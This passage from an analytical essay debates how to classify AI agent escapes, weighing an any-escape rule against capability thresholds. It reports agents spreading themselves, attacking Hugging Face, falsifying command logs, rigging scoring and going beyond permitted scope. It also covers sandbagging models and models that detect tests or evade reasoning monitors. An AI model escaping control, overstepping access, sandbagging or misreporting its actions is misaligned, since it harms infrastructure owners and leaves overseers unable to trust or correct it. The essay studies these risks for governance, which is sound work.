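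Whether a constant gap is reassuring depends on the kind of harm. Success in hacking depends on the attacker's skill relative to the defender's. If defenders use the best models to find and fix flaws, an agent with last year's model may find little to attack. Absolute skill matters more in helping someone make a biological weapon, because a model that gives adequate instructions does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. Even in hacking, the gap is reassuring only if defenders use their advantage. Rohlf points out that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms both relied on a flaw that attackers could exploit reliably only on older versions of Windows, and organisations often keep old systems running for years.

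In a 2025 comment, Segerie accepted that AI systems could not yet replicate at full scale on the internet. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that runs on open models and devises a separate attack for each machine it targets. A traditional worm relies on particular flaws, so fixing them halts it. The new worm can also run its model on the machines it takes over, so it does not have to earn money for computing. This worm and the chain of Qwen copies at Palisade Research make the spread of weak models much more plausible than it was in 2024.

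The claims about improvement remain untested. Researchers have shown that agents can spread across test networks, but not that an escaped agent can replace its model without help, earn enough to cover its costs for months or become more capable through selection. It is also unclear whether a population of agents would level off at a size that society could tolerate. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes useful tests, such as whether an agent can set up and pay for hosting that is hard to shut down and keep itself running there for a week. An agent that usually failed these tests would give the premise little support, but passing them would not be enough to show that an agent could become more capable.

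### Disputes about a threshold

Uncertainty about improvement would matter less if people could judge each escape honestly and quickly. The third premise is that a capability threshold makes this harder, because the developer has the most to lose and also holds most of the evidence. It has the weights, the test results and the staff who know how to get the most out of the model. If finding that the model exceeds the threshold would lead to a pause or a lawsuit, the developer has a reason to conclude that it doesn't. Even without lying, it can put a little less effort into testing or interpret an ambiguous result in its own favour.

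Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows how much can depend on judgement. The model did so well on most automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer show it was below Anthropic's threshold, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought it unlikely that the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher after three months of better tools and prompting, three thought it likely, and two thought it already could. Anthropic followed up with the five who thought it likely or already true, and found that they had either used a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the test. It described no similar follow-up with the other eleven. Anthropic may have been right about the five, but rechecking just the answers that pointed above the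 threshold could only make the model look less capable.

However, the any-escape rule only shifts such disputes to whether anyone had permitted the operation and whether the operators could have stopped it. The UK AI Security Institute could say that no model had escaped its sandbox because it had given its agents internet access on purpose. A company under the any-escape rule could likewise say that its agent was a long-running experiment, or that it could have stopped the agent at any time.

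If a company says it can stop an agent, outsiders can ask it to do so and see whether the activity ends. They have no equally direct way to check that a model is weak, since a failed test may reflect a poor tester. The any-escape rule therefore leaves less room for self-serving argument, though it still leaves some.

Lawmakers could also keep the threshold and shift the burden of proof to developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a meeting of leading Chinese and Western scientists, proposes that developers must convincingly show that their systems will not cross certain lines. If a company had to prove that its escaped model was weak, half-hearted testing would count against it. That would remove much of the incentive the third premise describes, without treating every escape by a weak model as a catastrophe.

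### What simplicity buys

A bright line is a rule that depends on one easily checked fact and leaves little to judgement. Lawyers have long debated when such rules are worth the mistakes they cause. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A speed limit is a rule, because lawmakers choose the number before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) treats precision as a separate matter, so a rule can be fixed in advance without being simple. For example, a rule could set different speed limits for every kind of vehicle and weather.

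The any-escape rule is simple and fixed in advance. A capability rule could also be fixed in advance if it specified the tests, tools and passing scores before any escape, though it would be more complicated. It becomes a standard if it refers only to "dangerous" models and a panel decides after each escape what that means. Much of the third premise is an objection to that kind of panel, so it is weaker against a capability rule whose tests are already in place.

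Kaplow also argues that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so they make most sense for events that happen often. Persistent escapes have been so rare that there may not yet be a clear case, which would normally favour a standard. But applying a standard takes time, and responders may have only hours. Doing the work in advance can be worthwhile even for a rare event if there will be no time to do it later, which is why buildings have evacuation plans.

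The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), explains why any such rule gives the wrong result in some cases. A rule is a generalisation that serves some purpose. A restaurant that bans dogs to spare its customers a nuisance will turn away a perfectly behaved dog and admit a screaming child. The ban is over-inclusive because it covers dogs that cause no nuisance, and under-inclusive because it misses other sources of nuisance. Someone who lets in every well-behaved dog has stopped following the rule and is judging each case by the rule's purpose instead.

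If the purpose is to identify events that are likely to lead to great harm, the any-escape rule wrongly counts the agent on the rented server and misses a powerful model that does enormous damage in an afternoon before its operators switch it off. The capability rule would miss the powerful model too, because it also requires persistence. It would also leave out a model that is weak when it escapes but becomes dangerous later.

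Schauer thought that people could sensibly keep a rule despite such mistakes when they distrust whoever would otherwise decide each case. The third premise is best read as applying this reasoning to weak escapes. It holds if developers and hurried officials would wrongly excuse enough dangerous escapes to do more harm than false alarms would, even if some weak escapes are not dangerous. Nobody has the data to make that comparison, because it would require a record of persistent escapes and of how people judged them.

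The fourth premise is about agreement as well as speed. Schelling (1980), an economist who studied bargaining and war, used the term "focal point" for an outcome on which people converge because each expects the others to notice it. He applied the idea to the Second World War, in which the main European armies did not use poison gas against each other in battle. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling explains that "no gas" is simple and unambiguous, whereas an agreement to use some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

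The rule "no escapes" has the same advantage over "no escapes by models above a certain level", because zero is easy to remember and rival companies and governments would not have to agree on a test. Models' ability to replicate has improved gradually, so any threshold for it will look arbitrary. An arbitrary threshold could still work, since regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft use numerical limits that they could have set somewhat higher or lower.

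Two things weaken the comparison with gas. First, each army held back because it feared retaliation, but an escaped agent is not party to any such understanding, so the focal point could restrain only the developers. Second, focal points matter most when people cannot negotiate. Companies and regulators can talk, publish definitions and revise them, so they have less need for a line that everyone would find without discussion.

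The claim that outsiders can apply the rule immediately is also too strong. As the volunteers found in September, outsiders often do not know who is running an agent, let alone whether the operator could stop it. They could publicly ask the operator to stop the activity, and presume that the agent had escaped if the activity continued past a deadline. This would need no access to the model and no test of its ability. But it would take a few days, and someone deliberately running a malicious agent could ignore the request, leading outsiders to mistake misuse for escape.

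### Red lines on replication

Several groups have proposed international limits on replication that do not mention capability, and a defender of the any-escape rule might cite them as precedents. One such limit is in a statement that the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) produced at a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Under the statement, AI systems must not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*.

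The omission of a capability level for replication looks deliberate, because other parts of the statement do set conditions. Its limit on cyberattacks covers only those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and its limit on weapons covers only AI that would substantially help in designing weapons of mass destruction. The statement also proposes that governments register models above certain levels of computation or capability.

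Later calls also set no capability condition. In 2025 the World Economic Forum gave unauthorised self-replication as an example of a boundary that AI systems must not cross. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Segerie helped to organise, suggests a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, but their signatures are weak evidence of support for that ban, because the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. The campaign also describes the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a start on putting red lines into practice, and those policies rely on capability thresholds.

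These proposals differ from the any-escape rule in what they prohibit. The Beijing statement concerns what a system can do, so a model could cross the line in a laboratory without escaping. Crossing the line does not require persistence either. The statement proposes red lines to avert a catastrophe, which implies that a system can cross one before any catastrophe has happened, just as someone who drives slightly too fast on an empty road breaks the speed limit without having an accident.

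The wording is also open to dispute. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful human approval are unclear. They were discussing AI systems that improve themselves, but the same problem arises when systems copy themselves. At Palisade Research, a person told the first Qwen agent to spread, and nobody separately approved the copies that its copies made. If the first instruction counts as approval for every later copy, one careless sentence from a user could authorise an unlimited number of copies. If it does not, and the line covers anything a model is able to do, then a small model that anyone can download has already crossed it.

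## The argument for a capability threshold

When people call an event a catastrophe, they halt projects, call in governments and expect explanations. Defenders of the capability rule therefore want to keep the word for events that deserve such a reaction. A definition that counts events before they do any damage is useful only if it tracks expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added together. The any-escape rule includes escapes by weak models, most of which would end without serious harm. Its critics say this makes risk estimates unreliable, prompts needlessly drastic responses, leads people to pay less attention and discourages companies from looking for escapes.

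The claim that escapes by weak models are mostly harmless depends on what "weak" means. If it means unable to do serious harm, the claim is true by definition but doesn't help anyone recognise a weak model. If it means doing badly on general tests, the claim is a prediction, and nobody has a record of persistent escapes to check it against.

The prediction has some indirect support. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) points out that early cases of AI-assisted fraud might lead banks to invest in detection, which would greatly reduce the potential for fraud before the losses became too large. Defenders have the same opportunity when a weak model does harm slowly. This reasoning fails for a model that is mediocre at most things but very good at one dangerous thing, so a capability rule has to measure dangerous abilities separately.

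### Risk estimates

An invented example shows how counting harmless escapes as catastrophes affects a risk estimate. Suppose analysts expect 20 harmless persistent escapes a year and one dangerous escape a century (0.01 a year). If escapes happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − *e*^(−*r*).

Under the any-escape rule, *r* is 20.01 and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is above 99.9999%, while under the capability rule *r* is 0.01 and the chance is about 1%. If a new safeguard halves the number of dangerous escapes, the improvement is visible only in the capability-rule estimate, which falls to about 0.5% while the any-escape estimate stays above 99.9999%.

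A defender of the any-escape rule could report the expected number of catastrophes instead of the chance of at least one. The safeguard would lower that number from 20.01 to 20.005, which is still too small a change to notice. A filter that stopped half of the harmless escapes and none of the dangerous ones would lower it to 10.01, so a developer judged by the count would choose the filter. But if each harmless escape costs $100,000 to clean up and each dangerous one does $100 billion in damage, the filter saves $1 million a year on average and the safeguard saves $500 million.

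Harmless escapes can still be informative. The same badly configured sandbox might let out a weak model this year and a strong one next year, so a fall in escapes by weak models could be the earliest sign that containment has improved. Supporters of the capability rule can accept this and track these escapes separately from catastrophes. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason, without counting them as crashes.

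Mistaken classification is a more serious problem for the capability rule. Suppose each of the 20 apparently harmless escapes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of involving a dangerous model that its testers underrated. That adds 0.02 dangerous escapes a year, twice as many as the rule counts. The true yearly chance of a dangerous escape would be about 3%, and the rule would miss two out of every three dangerous escapes. An analyst who knew the error rate could correct the estimate, and the corrected figure would still fall when a safeguard worked, but the correction would not help responders tell whether a particular escape had been misclassified.

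### Drastic responses

Suppose an international agreement requires governments to shut down the affected cloud region after every AI catastrophe. With the figures above, only about one in 2,000 catastrophes under the any-escape rule would be dangerous. If officials knew nothing else about an escape, and a shutdown always worked, each shutdown would prevent about $50 million in damage on average. A shutdown that cost less than this would be worthwhile. This is a point in favour of the any-escape rule, because it can be rational to respond to many false alarms when the worst case is bad enough.

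But hospitals, payrolls and shops may depend on a cloud region, and closing it could easily cost more than $50 million. Officials would also usually know something about the escape. If a day of checking could clear nearly all of the harmless cases, it would save nearly all of the cost, unless dangerous models did most of their damage on the first day.

Karnofsky sets out the general principle that the expected damage a precaution prevents should outweigh its downsides, including delays to useful applications. Precautions against capable models are already expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. An expense like that is much easier to justify for a leading model than for the small one on the rented server.

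Defenders of the any-escape rule can reply that governments could call every persistent escape a catastrophe and still treat the minor ones lightly. Officials would then need a second classification to identify the minor ones. They would have to base it on what the escaped model could do, which would reintroduce the capability threshold.

### Attention and disclosure

In the invented example, about 2,000 harmless escapes would be announced as catastrophes for each dangerous one, and people would probably stop paying attention. Hospital staff who hear monitor alarms all day learn to ignore some of them, though nobody has measured this effect for announcements about AI.

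The reaction to the Hugging Face attack shows how readily people doubt such announcements. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought the disclosure suited a company that needed to raise money. He said that when OpenAI describes its models as dangerous, investors hear that they are powerful. Other sceptics said the outcome was unsurprising because OpenAI's staff had switched off some of the safeguards. These people doubted the importance of an actual attack on a company. People would be much more sceptical of an announcement that a catastrophe had occurred because an agent was doing odd coding jobs.

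Repeated alarms might give responders useful practice. Fire drills do this without making people complacent, but that is partly because people learn afterwards that it was a drill, and calling every drill a real fire would undo the benefit.

The effect on companies may matter more than the effect on the public. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and Google decided it did not need to disclose the one involving Gemini. If every persistent escape counted as a catastrophe, the most careful companies would report the most catastrophes. If a catastrophe also led to a pause or a lawsuit, companies would have a reason to search less, keep fewer records and run fewer realistic tests.

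One reply, suggested by Thickstun's point, is that companies may be glad to disclose escapes if stories about danger impress investors. That may be true of an incident a company can describe as unprecedented, but it is less likely when the incident brings legal penalties. A better reply is that lawmakers can require reports whatever an escape is called, as the EU's Code of Practice does when a model copies its weights out. This would remove much of the problem if a report did not automatically bring a penalty.

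The capability rule creates its own bad incentive by rewarding half-hearted testing. Developers can also dispute what a threshold requires, and a second condition gives them more to dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes a dispute from February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model that the company rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. Safety experts said that OpenAI had skipped protections against misalignment that its own policy required at that level. OpenAI answered that the protections applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability.

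### Weak escapes as warnings

A warning shot is an incident with limited harm that shows people a larger danger. If weak models escape first, people might learn to contain AI systems while mistakes still do little harm. Some defenders of the any-escape rule would add that calling these escapes catastrophes makes people take the lesson seriously.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has relayed a gloomier view from the head of an AI company. According to Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the executive told Russell that governments would not intervene effectively until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. This is a second-hand report of one unnamed person's opinion. If the opinion is right, a harmless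 escape would not lead governments to intervene effectively, even if people called it a catastrophe.

What happened after July 2026 gives some evidence about how institutions respond to a warning. The companies took these steps:

- On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety policy, in an upcoming model called Astra. It explained the decision in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
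- By 18 August, OpenAI was rewriting that policy, as Constantin reported.
- On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.
- In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger standards across the industry.
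- On 30 November, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

These substantial changes followed an incident that some people saw as a warning shot but that did not count as a catastrophe on a strict reading of either rule. It is hard to tell how much the incident caused them. OpenAI's October paper makes the link directly. But the announcement about Astra followed new test results, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause, argues more generally that the risks of AI depend heavily on developers' choices. The companies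 may have been reacting to more capable models as much as to the attack.

There is less evidence about governments. ABC News reported that the attack renewed calls for regulation, including one from Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress. President Trump signed an order creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, but he did so in June, before the attack. Companies took all of the listed steps voluntarily, so those steps do not refute the executive whom Russell quoted.

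The July attack also involved strong models, so it may be poor evidence of how people would react to a weak one. Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, took the attack as a warning "to not make them smarter". That conclusion would be harder to draw from an agent that could barely do paid coding work. If a weak model escaped and stayed free, this would instead show that hosting companies and payment services tolerate agents without owners. Those businesses could learn from that, but it would be a poor guide to how fast developers should build stronger models.

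Calling such an escape a catastrophe would probably keep it from serving as a warning. The word might attract attention the first time, but people would look for the damage and find none. Someone who learned that there had been 20 AI catastrophes last year, and had noticed none of them, could reasonably conclude that AI catastrophes are mild. The term "warning shot" avoids this problem because it conveys both that the harm was small and that a greater danger exists.

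### Tripwires and company thresholds

A capability rule needs a stated level, and the obvious places to look for one are the thresholds that companies already use. Karnofsky calls these tripwires: capabilities that could pose serious catastrophic risks, and that would oblige a developer to have strong protections in place. A good tripwire should meet five criteria:

- It fits a plausible account of how a model could harm society.
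- Reducing the risk to a low level could require difficult precautions.
- Without those precautions, the potential damage is very high. There should be a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, or both.
- The description is precise enough to guide the design of the hardest practical tests, which Karnofsky calls "limit evals".
- The capability might emerge fairly soon.

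Karnofsky proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns persuasion and one concerns automating AI research. None covers a model's ability to copy itself or keep running. A weak model's ability to persist would meet some of his criteria for a tripwire, since there are plausible accounts of how it could cause harm and testers could measure it. It would fail the damage criterion, because a model that cannot do serious harm has almost no chance of causing $10 billion in losses. Karnofsky suggests that evasion of oversight might merit its own tripwire, and he presents the whole list as a sketch. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

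Three leading developers have thresholds relevant to escape. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for misaligned AI systems in important positions and another for automated research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides loss of control into three tiers, which it calls exploratory except where they concern self-improving AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a level for stealth and two higher levels for AI research.

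| Developer | Capability threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | People rely heavily on the system, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Public reports on the system's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all of its researchers at up to five times the cost, or AI work doubles the pace of progress | Stronger security, records of all critical development work, outside review |
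| OpenAI, loss of control, tier 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evades detection | Safeguards suited to the model, and no deployment if the remaining risk is too high |
| OpenAI, loss of control, tier 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can evade control without monitors reliably noticing | As for tier 2 |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | Google cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | Regular risk assessments, with extra safeguards if needed |
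| Google, AI research | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or can fully replace a research team at similar cost | A safety case and stronger security |

All of these thresholds would exclude the agent on the rented server, because its model is small, nobody relies on it, and it has no access to anything sensitive. In this sense, the companies' policies support the capability rule. A model's weakness can also be part of the argument that it is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

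However, companies use these thresholds to choose safeguards before anything goes wrong, not to classify events afterwards. Similarly, a building code may require sprinklers above a certain height, but a building's height doesn't determine whether a fire in it was a disaster. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems illustrates the difference. A model might meet it while working inside the company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors. If a copy then escaped to a rented server, it would lose the trusted position that helped the model meet the threshold. If the threshold were used to classify events, it might therefore no longer apply once the copy had escaped.

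OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds. It requires safeguards before deployment for a model with High capability, and during development for one with Critical capability. After the July attack on Hugging Face, Nolan reported that several safety experts thought the models responsible had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, or by carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

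Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading the models qualified, but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute. It was unclear whether the flaws the models had used were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. An attack on one company is weak evidence about what a model could do to many, so the incident could not settle whether the models met the first test, even if everyone agreed on what had happened.

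Two weeks later, OpenAI used the same threshold as intended when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. According to its governance framework, the company has deliberately treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic (2026) took a similar approach in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research, but admitted that confidently ruling out that capability was becoming harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

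This caution makes sense before release, when a mistake means an unnecessary safeguard or a delay. After an escape, the same approach would count the escape as a catastrophe whenever nobody could prove the model harmless. If proof were usually impossible, the capability rule would give almost the same results as the any-escape rule, including most of its false alarms.

### Where the line could go

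Analysts could set the threshold at the ability to persist, to grow, to cause damage of a stated size, or to defeat attempts at recovery. They can judge how well each option would work by considering a model that barely meets or barely misses it.

**Persistence.** The any-escape rule and the capability rule both already require an escaped system to have persisted, so a capability threshold set at the ability to persist would exclude only the few models that had survived by luck. Even those would be hard to exclude in practice. If a model has a 10% chance of surviving a determined attempt to shut it down, one in ten of its escapes will look persistent, and responders who see only that escape cannot tell luck from skill.

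In the earlier population model, suppose that defenders remove copies at a rate of 1 a month and each copy makes 1.05 new ones a month. On average, a hundred copies would become about 180 after a year. If each copy made only 0.95 a month, about 55 would remain. Defenders who worked 5% faster could stop the first population from growing, so a small change in defences might determine whether a borderline model's population grows or shrinks.

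A threshold at faster growth, such as a population that doubles every month, would be less sensitive to this and would pick out the cases in which responders were running out of time. Growth can also turn a small harm into a large one, since a million agents that each waste $1,000 worth of computing do $1 billion in damage. But a growth threshold would count a harmless swarm and miss a single agent that was helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies' thresholds give growth little weight. OpenAI mentions the ability to gain resources despite active countermeasures only as an example of tier 3, which also requires a model to outperform the best human experts, so a mediocre model that spread quickly would not reach that tier.

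**Damage.** A damage threshold comes closest to the purpose of the capability rule, but people disagree widely about how much damage it should require. OpenAI's governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, much like California's law. Karnofsky's lower figure is $10 billion. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A model whose escape would probably do $3 billion in damage is therefore above OpenAI's line, below Karnofsky's and far below Anthropic's. If that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure might be between $300 million and $30 billion, so even people who agreed on a line might disagree about whether the model crosses it.

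The threshold also has to include a probability. Karnofsky's words "substantial" and "nontrivial" leave unclear whether to count a model whose escape has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage. A rule could count any escape with at least a 1% chance of causing $10 billion or more in damage, which would include this one. Forecasters might still disagree about whether the chance was 1%, but their disagreement would be about the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

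**Resistance to recovery.** Google's stealth level and OpenAI's tier 3 both concern models that could undermine or evade human control, and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage with irreversible effects. To apply this idea to escapes, analysts would have to specify whose efforts the model must defeat, and for how long. A borderline model might hide successfully from a hosting company and from one country's police, but not from several governments working with the largest cloud providers. Whether it met the threshold would depend on whether analysts assumed international cooperation when they set it.

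The damage and recovery thresholds give different results for an agent that nobody can remove but that cannot do serious harm. A damage threshold based on the agent's present model would exclude this agent, which would keep the number of false alarms low. However, if the agent later switched to a stronger model, it would be dangerous and nobody could remove it. A damage threshold would cover this case only if it included a forecast of the harm the agent might do after an upgrade.

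## Judging a model's capability after it has escaped

Developers test a model before release, in a setting they control. Anyone who applies a capability threshold after an escape has to work with whatever evidence the system has left, and has five questions to answer:

- Which model is the agent running on?
- Has anyone altered the model, including the agent itself?
- What tools and computing power does it have?
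- How many copies are running?
- Are the copies cooperating?

Earlier test results are a good guide only if the model is known and nobody has altered it. Even then, the tests usually cover a single copy using the tester's tools.

### Known and unknown models

An escaped model's capability is easiest to judge when the model is known and its developer still has an identical copy of the weights. The developer can test that copy in a closed environment for as long as necessary. OpenAI was in roughly this position once it had connected its agents to the July attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded from OpenAI's records that about 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though other models might have played a small part.

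Wijk and colleagues could not test the research model, because OpenAI had encrypted it and closed it to researchers after the attack. This made another attack less likely, but it ruled out the most direct way to find out what the model could do. They relied instead on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol was one of the two models under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the attacking agents had also falsified the record of some of their commands, though all the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

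A model with the same weights can behave very differently depending on the software and instructions it runs with. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that its customers' agents use. The difference is in inclination rather than ability, but a tester who used only the customer version would have seen almost none of the behaviour that led to the attack.

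Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, had a much harder time judging the model's capability. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not know which model had attacked it. The attacker could have been a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without safeguards.

The two companies eventually identified the attacker from passwords and account names, not from its skill at hacking. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files from an outside account that its agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

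The agent on the rented server might leave fewer clues. If it sends its requests to a commercial model, the provider could identify the model from its records. If it runs its own copy, investigators would need the files on the server. If those files exactly matched a published model, investigators would know which one it was, at least until the agent switched to another. But further training changes the weights, and test results for the original might then overstate or understate the agent's capability.

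Outsiders depend on the developer for most of this information. Three days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company planned to publish a technical report but had given no date. Wijk and colleagues published their findings on 26 August, five weeks after the disclosure. An official who needed those findings to apply a capability rule could not have classified the attack until then.

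### Tests that understate a model

Once investigators have a model to test, they have to allow for the elicitation gap, since the model may be able to do more than a test shows. One cause of the gap is that testers often stop a model too soon. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by giving models much larger token budgets than published tests usually allow, and repeated chances to submit an answer.

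| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

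The mathematics figure is rough, because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. Hacking matters more after an escape. When McFadyen and colleagues tested ten models on 71 hacking tasks, the scores of all ten were still rising when the budget ran out at 50 million tokens. Newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate their capability more than that of older models.

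A model's capability also depends on the software around it. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on general office and research tasks with three programs for planning and using tools. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between the best program and the worst, or by 14 points if runs spoiled by a software fault count as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the program, but the results did not support this. Part of the difference may come from the tools, since the simplest program had a different set from the other two.

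An investigator therefore shouldn't clear a model just because it scores 10 points below a threshold in one set-up. A test can also overstate what an escaped agent can do. An agent that pays for its own computing may be unable to afford 50 million tokens for a single task, and would then be weaker in practice than in a test that allowed that many. The investigator needs to know what resources the agent has now and what it could plausibly get.

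### Models that hide their ability

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team trained two of five models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models.

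When the rules allowed the second team to train the models, it classified two of them correctly. Training was much better at restoring hidden ability than at showing which models had hidden it. A single correct demonstration of the task brought both sandbaggers back to full performance, but training sometimes improved the honest models too.

This helps the capability rule, because the investigator needs to know what a model can do, regardless of why it failed earlier. But the method requires the model's weights, so investigators can't use it on a system they can only observe from outside. It also requires correct demonstrations of the task, which may be difficult to get for the most dangerous tasks. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities may be harder to restore in a model that sandbags for its own reasons than in one trained to respond to a password.

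Without the weights, an investigator can judge the model only by its answers. Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking an impairment can use a multiple-choice test. A patient who doesn't know the answers will do about as well as chance, whereas one who does much worse must know the right answers in order to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models that were told to underperform. The test did not work, because the models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the right answers.

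*Propensities Please* (2026) identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that sandbagging means performing worse than one can, and the tester may not know how well the model can perform. Some researchers instead look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. But *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that detectors of this kind generalise poorly from one type of deception to another.

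Models can adjust their behaviour for a test only if they recognise it as one, and Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that this had become more common. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Astra recognises when it is being evaluated, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, thought this made Apollo's tests much less useful. Astra's result might therefore mean that it behaves better, or that it recognised the test. Reading Astra's reasoning might not show which, since OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when told to.

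### Many agents at once

Capability tests usually measure one agent, but an escaped model may run as many copies. Suppose a break-in has four steps, and each agent has a 10% chance of working out any one step. A lone agent completes all four about once in 10,000 attempts. If a hundred agents work separately, the chance that any of them completes the break-in is about 1%. If they share each solution they find, the chance is about 99.99%.

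The real advantage would be smaller, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading a budget over separate attempts helped least on tasks in which the agent's actions change its environment, such as programming. Agents can also get in one another's way, as the ones in July sometimes did.

But groups can do things that make no sense for an agent on its own. Some of the July agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. For example, they set traps that would send back details of the scoring after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Wijk and colleagues think that the group reached several milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran, though confirming this would take further experiments.

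### What conduct reveals

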